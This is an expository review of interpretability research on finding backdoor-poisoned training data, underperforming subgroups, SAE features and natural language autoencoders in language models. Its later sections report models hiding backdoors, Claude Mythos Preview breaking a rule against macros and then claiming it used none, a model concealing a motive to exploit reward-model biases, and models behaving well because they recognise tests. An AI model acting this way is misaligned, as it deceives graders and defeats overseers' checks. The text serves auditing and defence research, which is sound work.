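*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) found that inputs with a trigger form separate clusters on a t-SNE map of a language model's final layer. Such maps can exaggerate clusters, so the number of poisoned examples a method finds is better evidence. Zhao, Xu and colleagues report these numbers in *GradSentry* (2026) for CUBE, an earlier method that clusters hidden states with HDBSCAN. They poisoned a tenth of the examples used to fine-tune Llama-2-7B, using four sets of questions and four kinds of trigger.

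CUBE found 98% to 100% of the poisoned examples, and the attack failed completely in all 16 combinations after filtering. But CUBE also discarded many clean examples. In the worst case, its F1 was 0.31 and its recall 0.99, which implies a precision of about 0.19, so it discarded roughly half of the training data to remove the tenth that was poisoned. Even so, filtering lowered the model's accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

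Clustering gradients, which describe how each example would change the model's weights, was far more precise. GraCeFul, which does this, had an F1 of at least 0.94, although it missed about a tenth of the poison in one set of questions. Both methods did worse when poison was very rare or made up most of the data. Zhao and colleagues instead scored each example's gradient separately and found all the poison at every share from 1% to 90%.

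All the poisoned answers in these tests contained the same invitation to click a malicious link, which may have made them easier to find. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) uses such repetition by clustering the wording of suspicious responses. Adding text-only clustering to the comparison would show how much the hidden states contribute.

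Real poison may also be much rarer than one example in ten. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens and found that a backdoor takes about the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the data set. They therefore make up a share of the largest data set about 43 times smaller than their share of the smallest, and clustering the whole data set is less likely to isolate them as it grows.

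One response is to examine small groups of inputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) scored 518 groups of ten prompts by differences in activations. The group about Harry Potter, the trigger, scored about 5.9 standard deviations above average. This method can work only if the prompts happen to include the trigger.

Attackers can also train a model to hide its backdoor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that activation-based detectors recognised a simple trigger well but performed near chance on a model trained this way. Some poisoning uses no trigger, and *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports that activation clustering and similar methods had detection rates below 4% on text summarisers poisoned without one.

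### Groups on which a classifier does badly

Classifiers can also fail on part of a class without any attack. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, cite an X-ray classifier that was much worse at recognising collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain. Drains are the usual treatment, so patients without one most need a diagnosis. Their method, GEORGE, looks for such groups without labels for them, then trains a new classifier to do better on them.

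These methods use the activations of the last hidden layer because the network's output depends only on them. If the network is much more accurate on one group than on another, the two groups' activations must also differ, at least in part.

GEORGE compresses the activations with UMAP and clusters each class separately, using the silhouette to choose K. k-means often missed small clusters, so GEORGE then splits the clusters further and keeps the small ones that seem genuine. The new classifier minimises the average loss of whichever cluster is doing worst:

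max_c (1/n_c) Σ_{x in c} loss(x)

Suppose 950 examples have an average loss of 0.1 and the other 50 have an average loss of 1.0. Ordinary training minimises the overall average, 0.145, while GEORGE minimises the average for the worse group, 1.0. The table gives accuracy in per cent, measured with the true groups.

| Task | Worst group before | Worst group after | Overall before | Overall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
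| Land birds or water birds | 63.3 | 76.2 | 97.3 | 95.7 |
| Digits below 5, or 5 and above | 93.9 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 98.1 |
| Blond or not blond | 40.3 | 53.7 | 95.7 | 94.6 |

The classifier did badly on birds against an unusual background and on blond men, who made up 6% of blond faces. One cluster contained about 88% of the blond men, but they made up only about 14% of that cluster. Retraining with the true groups raised worst-group accuracy to 89.3%, so the impure clusters were a serious limitation. Clustering activations from BiT, a network pretrained on a much larger image collection, raised worst-group accuracy to 87.3%, but the classifier's own activations worked better on the other data sets.

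For photographs of skin lesions, retraining hardly changed the results, but the clusters were useful. About half of the photographs of benign lesions included a coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, GEORGE also found a cluster in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy. The classifier's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one, was 0.957 overall but 0.875 when the benign lesions were limited to those that had needed a biopsy.

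### Clustering the pixels that mattered

Activation clusters may reflect a property that the output ignores. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) reduces this problem by clustering maps of which pixels mattered. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, start from the output score and pass it back through the model, dividing each unit's score R_j among its inputs according to their contributions z_ij:

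R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

If a unit has a score of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive scores of 4 and 2. The scores that reach the pixels form a heatmap. SpRAy shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and applies spectral clustering, which links similar heatmaps and looks for groups with only weak links between them. A person then inspects the classes with clearly separate clusters.

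The heatmaps for pictures of horses formed four clusters. One highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings, and two highlighted a source tag, a line of text that appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag weakened the prediction "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

That classifier was an older kind of model than a neural network. A neural network trained for the same task ignored the tag, but SpRAy revealed that it partly relied on the padding around the picture to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing the reliance on padding.

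The tag produced one cluster for portrait pictures and another for landscape ones, probably because its position differed. A single cue can therefore produce more than one cluster. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues, 2019) uses the same backward pass to show which pixels put an image into a k-means cluster, which might help to reveal the trigger in a poisoned cluster.

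*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested whether SpRAy could supply the groups for several correction methods, including the retraining objective that GEORGE uses. Most of the training sets had 800 images, with only 8 in each rare group. SpRAy worked poorly with such small groups and with complex features. The most consistent correction method, which needs no groups, alters images until the classifier's prediction changes, and a person or a reliable model then judges whether it should have changed.

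### Why narrow questions suit clustering

Finding poisoned data takes only two clusters per class and, as with the detector of unfamiliar inputs, nobody has to name them. The retraining test works even if no one identifies the trigger. "Blond men" would have been a poor name for GEORGE's cluster for that group, since about six in seven of its members were other people, but retraining with the cluster still improved accuracy on actual blond men.

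An open-ended explanation usually comes with no list of true members to compare with the cluster. SpRAy is more open-ended than the other two methods, and it found cues that no researcher had planted, unlike the coloured squares on the cat and dog photographs. But its findings led to easily tested predictions, such as what would happen without the tag.

People checking real data don't know which examples are poisoned, so when a detector flags nothing, they can't tell whether the data are clean or the detector failed. In Tamang's tests on CIFAR-10, the detector flagged no images in three of the five runs on clean data, and none in any of the five runs with the most poison.

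## Networks too large for a person to inspect

Explaining a large language model as a whole takes far more clusters than finding poisoned data, and the attempt can fail in three ways. It may require too much computation, it may produce too many clusters for a person to read, or the recorded inputs may contain so few examples of the behaviour that matters that even reading every cluster will not reveal it.

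### The cost of computing

In 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Later releases cover whole families of open models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team also trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, and some models that cover several layers at once. Qwen-Scope is a similar collection for the Qwen models.

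Gemma Scope 2 involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The five Gemma models have about 44 billion parameters in total, so the tools for inspecting them have more than twenty times as many. The storage is about 4,000 times what the earlier example would need to save 100 million activations from each of 32 layers. The first Gemma Scope, released in 2024 for the Gemma 2 models, needed about a fifth as much storage and contained more than 30 million features.

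This work takes a lot of resources, but it only has to be done once per model. Anyone can then download the features, and the next problem is what to do with millions of them.

### Millions of clusters to read

Suppose a model has 80 layers and a researcher makes 32,000 clusters at each, as many as in the largest MFAs of Shafran and colleagues. Reading all 2.56 million clusters at two minutes each would take about 85,000 hours, or 43 years of full-time work. Neighbouring layers have much in common, so the researcher might record only every fifth layer, but reading those clusters would still take more than eight years, by which time the developer would have replaced the model many times.

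A language model can label all the clusters instead. If 95% of its labels are right, the other 128,000 are wrong. A person can check a random sample of 400 labels in two days and estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points. But the sample doesn't show which of the unchecked labels are wrong.

A 5% error rate in the labels may not matter for a rough picture of what a layer represents, but it matters a great deal in a search for something rare. Suppose 20 clusters really concern deceiving the user, and one in a thousand of the wrong labels mentions deception. A search for "deception" then returns about 19 correct clusters and 128 incorrect ones.

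Testing the labels automatically helps. If a test flags 90% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones, it misses 12,800 wrong labels, and the search returns about 13 incorrect clusters instead of 128. This calculation assumes mistakes are spread evenly, but a labeller is probably more likely to fail on clusters unlike anything people have described before, and some of those may be the ones a safety researcher most wants to find.

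### Behaviour that the sample misses

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10 million tokens. A sample of 100 million tokens will contain about ten cases. If the researcher has set HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size to 50, those ten cases can't form their own cluster, so HDBSCAN will treat them as noise or put them in a larger cluster with a harmless name. A sample would need about 500 million tokens to contain 50 cases. A sample of 100,000 tokens, the size Specht and colleagues used, has only a 1% chance of containing even one.

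A behaviour that occurs about once in 10 million tokens will still happen about 100,000 times a day if people generate a trillion tokens a day with the model. If a random sample of 100 million tokens contained no cases of a behaviour, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that the behaviour occurs less than about once in 33 million tokens.

Finding a problem is much easier than ruling one out. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

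Comparing two versions of a model can avoid the sampling problem. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used models with planted backdoors and other hidden behaviours, and developed auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights. These methods work without sample text that includes the trigger, but they require an earlier version of the model that lacks the behaviour.

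They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Someone who clustered activations from ordinary text could easily miss the hidden knowledge, because it might affect the output only in unusual circumstances.

### Agents, and searches that start from a behaviour

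AI agents can run experiments as well as propose labels. Tigges and colleagues also tested their agents' neuron descriptions by asking a model to write text from a description alone. The resulting text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The test is demanding because a vague or mistaken description would give the model little guidance. An agent could similarly test a cluster's name by writing new texts from it and checking whether their activations fall near the cluster's centroid.

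The descriptions most precisely predicted activations in the top or bottom 3% of a neuron's range, which is also where neurons exerted most of their influence. An agent that describes clusters may likewise do better with members near the centroid than with those on the boundary.

Reading only the clusters or features involved in a particular behaviour takes much less work. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's checks on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find the features that mattered causally. A common version of this calculation gives each feature the score

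score = z × ∂y/∂z

where z is the feature's activity and ∂y/∂z is how fast the output y changes with it. A feature with an activity of 3 and a slope of 0.2 scores 0.6. One with an activity of 10 and a slope of 0.01 scores only 0.1, although it is much more active. Reading the 50 highest-scoring features at two minutes each takes less than two hours. In Mythos Preview, the SAE's features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

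The score is approximate because the slope may change with the feature's activity, so researchers still need to intervene on the most promising features. The larger limitation is that this kind of search can only explain behaviour that someone has already noticed.

### Putting a single activation into words

A cluster needs many members before anyone can see what they share. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a single activation, so it could in principle describe one of the ten rare cases in the sample. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One motive, according to Anthropic's explanation for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is that the outputs of SAEs and similar tools are themselves complex and hard to interpret.

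An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study.

1. Record an activation h at one layer of the model.
2. Insert h into the prompt of the first copy, the verbaliser, in place of one token. The verbaliser then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give only the description to the second copy, the reconstructor, which turns it back into a vector ĥ.
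4. Adjust both copies so that ĥ comes closer to h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

This is the structure of an SAE with a text in the middle instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure its accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average of all activations. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The same formula works for k-means, which scores 1 − 10.67/202.67, or 0.95, with two clusters on the six-point example.

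At first, the verbaliser produced nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. For each text, they asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be processing at the point where the text stopped. Training on these summaries gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduced unknown biases. An NLA's descriptions may partly reflect Opus's guesses about what a language model processes.

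The training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, such as one that carries information in the order of the sentences. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

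They also tested the descriptions on information that an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation makes it clear. The descriptions generally became more informative during training, though some gains were small. On one classification test, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

### What auditors found

The researchers used NLAs while checking Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered an English prompt in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions had referred to Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. These examples strongly support the descriptions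 because they exist whether or not the NLA is reliable.

In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate analysis with SAE features supported this. Mythos Preview also broke a rule against using macros, a kind of shortcut in code, then added a line stating that it had used none. The NLA descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model had never mentioned.

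Another use is to find out whether a model represents its situation as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as "aware" if the description of any of them indicated a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as aware, and both were about designing tests. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

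The measure counts a response as aware if any one of 50 descriptions mentions a test, which makes it sensitive to rare mistakes. If each description had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, 4.9% of responses would count as aware. The coding sessions are a useful control, but conversations that look like exam questions might produce more false mentions than coding does. Changing the inputs gives better evidence. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations tested. Steering the model towards or away from representing the situation as a test also moved the measure in the expected direction.

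The most complete test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its developers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. One supposed bias favoured recipes with chocolate. The developers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases while concealing the reason. An AI agent had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting them.

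*We Can Now Read What Claude Is Thinking. Kind Of*, an article about the research, reports that agents without access to any training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. SAEs did not reliably help. When agents could search the documents about the invented study, ordinary text search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

Some of the successes may have another explanation. The NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the Oxford study. When the verbaliser mentioned the study, it may have been using that knowledge as well as the activation. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to uncover the secret, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to know what a particular activation represents. A good control would be to give the same verbaliser activations from the unaltered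 Haiku 3.5. If it still mentioned the Oxford study, the information would have come from the verbaliser.

### False details and missing information

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text. For example, the description for a passage about Korean historical records included a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were right more often than statements about names or quotations. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more reliable. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training.

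Deleting a true statement from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. This suggests that true statements carry more of the information about the activation, but the difference was too noisy to check individual statements. All of these findings concern facts about the text, which a reader can check by looking at it. The error rate for statements about what a model "suspected" is unknown because readers can't check them that way.

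NLAs can also miss things. In the audit of Haiku 3.5, descriptions from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model biases, while those from an NLA trained two-thirds of the way through did not. In a test of whether a model would resort to blackmail, the NLA's descriptions indicated awareness of being tested less often than the model itself mentioned it, partly because tokens were sampled at random. If the relevant passage takes up 30 tokens of a 5,000-token response, 50 random tokens will miss it about 74% of the time. But even the descriptions of tokens next to such passages did not mention a test.

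Describing every token in a 10,000-token conversation, at about 500 tokens per description, requires 5 million tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider NLAs impractical for much longer texts. Training also takes a lot of computation. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement stage alone took 16 high-end GPUs a day and a half.

NLAs therefore still leave too much to read, since nobody will read 5 million tokens to understand one conversation. The researchers suggest having language models search, summarise or cluster the descriptions. Clusters of descriptions would be easier to check than clusters of activations because people can read the descriptions, but any false statements in them would affect the clusters.

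### Explaining one model with another

NLAs and machine labelling both use one language model that nobody fully understands to explain another. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a verbaliser can make up the thoughts that researchers want to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The verbaliser could also infer things that are not in the activation. A linear probe or an SAE is less able to do this because its calculations are much simpler.

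Researchers can test the descriptions by prediction and intervention rather than take them on trust, so the objection isn't decisive. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 completed a rhyme about someone who "saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. They then added the difference between the vectors to the model's activation. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending the rhyme with "rabbit" and usually ended it with "mouse" or "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd.

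Adding a vector made from the word "mouse" might just make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, which made odd numbers much more common. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. However, the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. They also compared the result with a random vector, which is a weak control, and editing an unrelated part of the description would have been better.

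Tests like these don't require anyone to understand the verbaliser, because a person can count how many answers are odd. Where another language model does the judging, people can check a sample of its decisions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions for mentions of testing and agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time. The same argument applies to machine-labelled clusters. But testing a description can only show whether its statements are right, not what it leaves out, so the circularity is less of a problem for what a model reports than for what it omits.

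### What the laboratories are aiming for

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team dropped near-complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's post, proposes choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on proxy tasks, concrete tests that stand in for the real goal. Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda notes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this direction came from the difference between just two prompts.

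The team's experience with SAEs also influenced the decision. The team spent much of 2024 reducing SAEs' reconstruction error without learning how a given error affected their usefulness. The researchers expected classifiers built from a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they were mostly wrong. Nanda says SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but simple probes and steering vectors do better when a researcher already knows which concept to look for. Activation clusters probably have the same strength and weakness, since clustering also groups data without a concept chosen in advance. The team still released Gemma Scope 2, although Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team had made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

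Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead, according to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. Some people think this conclusion came too early. One commenter on the team's post argued that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's theories would prove useful. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that if every method has to beat simpler alternatives on a practical task, the surviving methods may not be the ones that produce understanding.

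Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team used to focus on breaking networks into parts and explaining how the parts interact, but now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading its written reasoning may reveal less. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's activations directly. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this.

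Goodfire is more hopeful about reading a whole network. Cammarata argues that agents can study neurons and circuits directly and run large-scale experiments. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. He describes his retrained version of InceptionV1 as the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable.

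Even if his estimates are right, a large model would have many unexplained parts. In a network with a million neurons, each with a positive and a negative pole, the 2% to 4% of poles he doesn't yet understand would number 40,000 to 80,000. If these belong to ordinary neurons that nobody has studied carefully yet, more work by agents should explain most of them. If they matter mainly in rare situations, a nearly complete description could still miss the behaviour an auditor is looking for. The percentage alone doesn't show which is true. A better test would be to plant a rare behaviour in a network, have agents describe its neurons or clusters using only ordinary text, and see whether another team could predict the behaviour from the descriptions.
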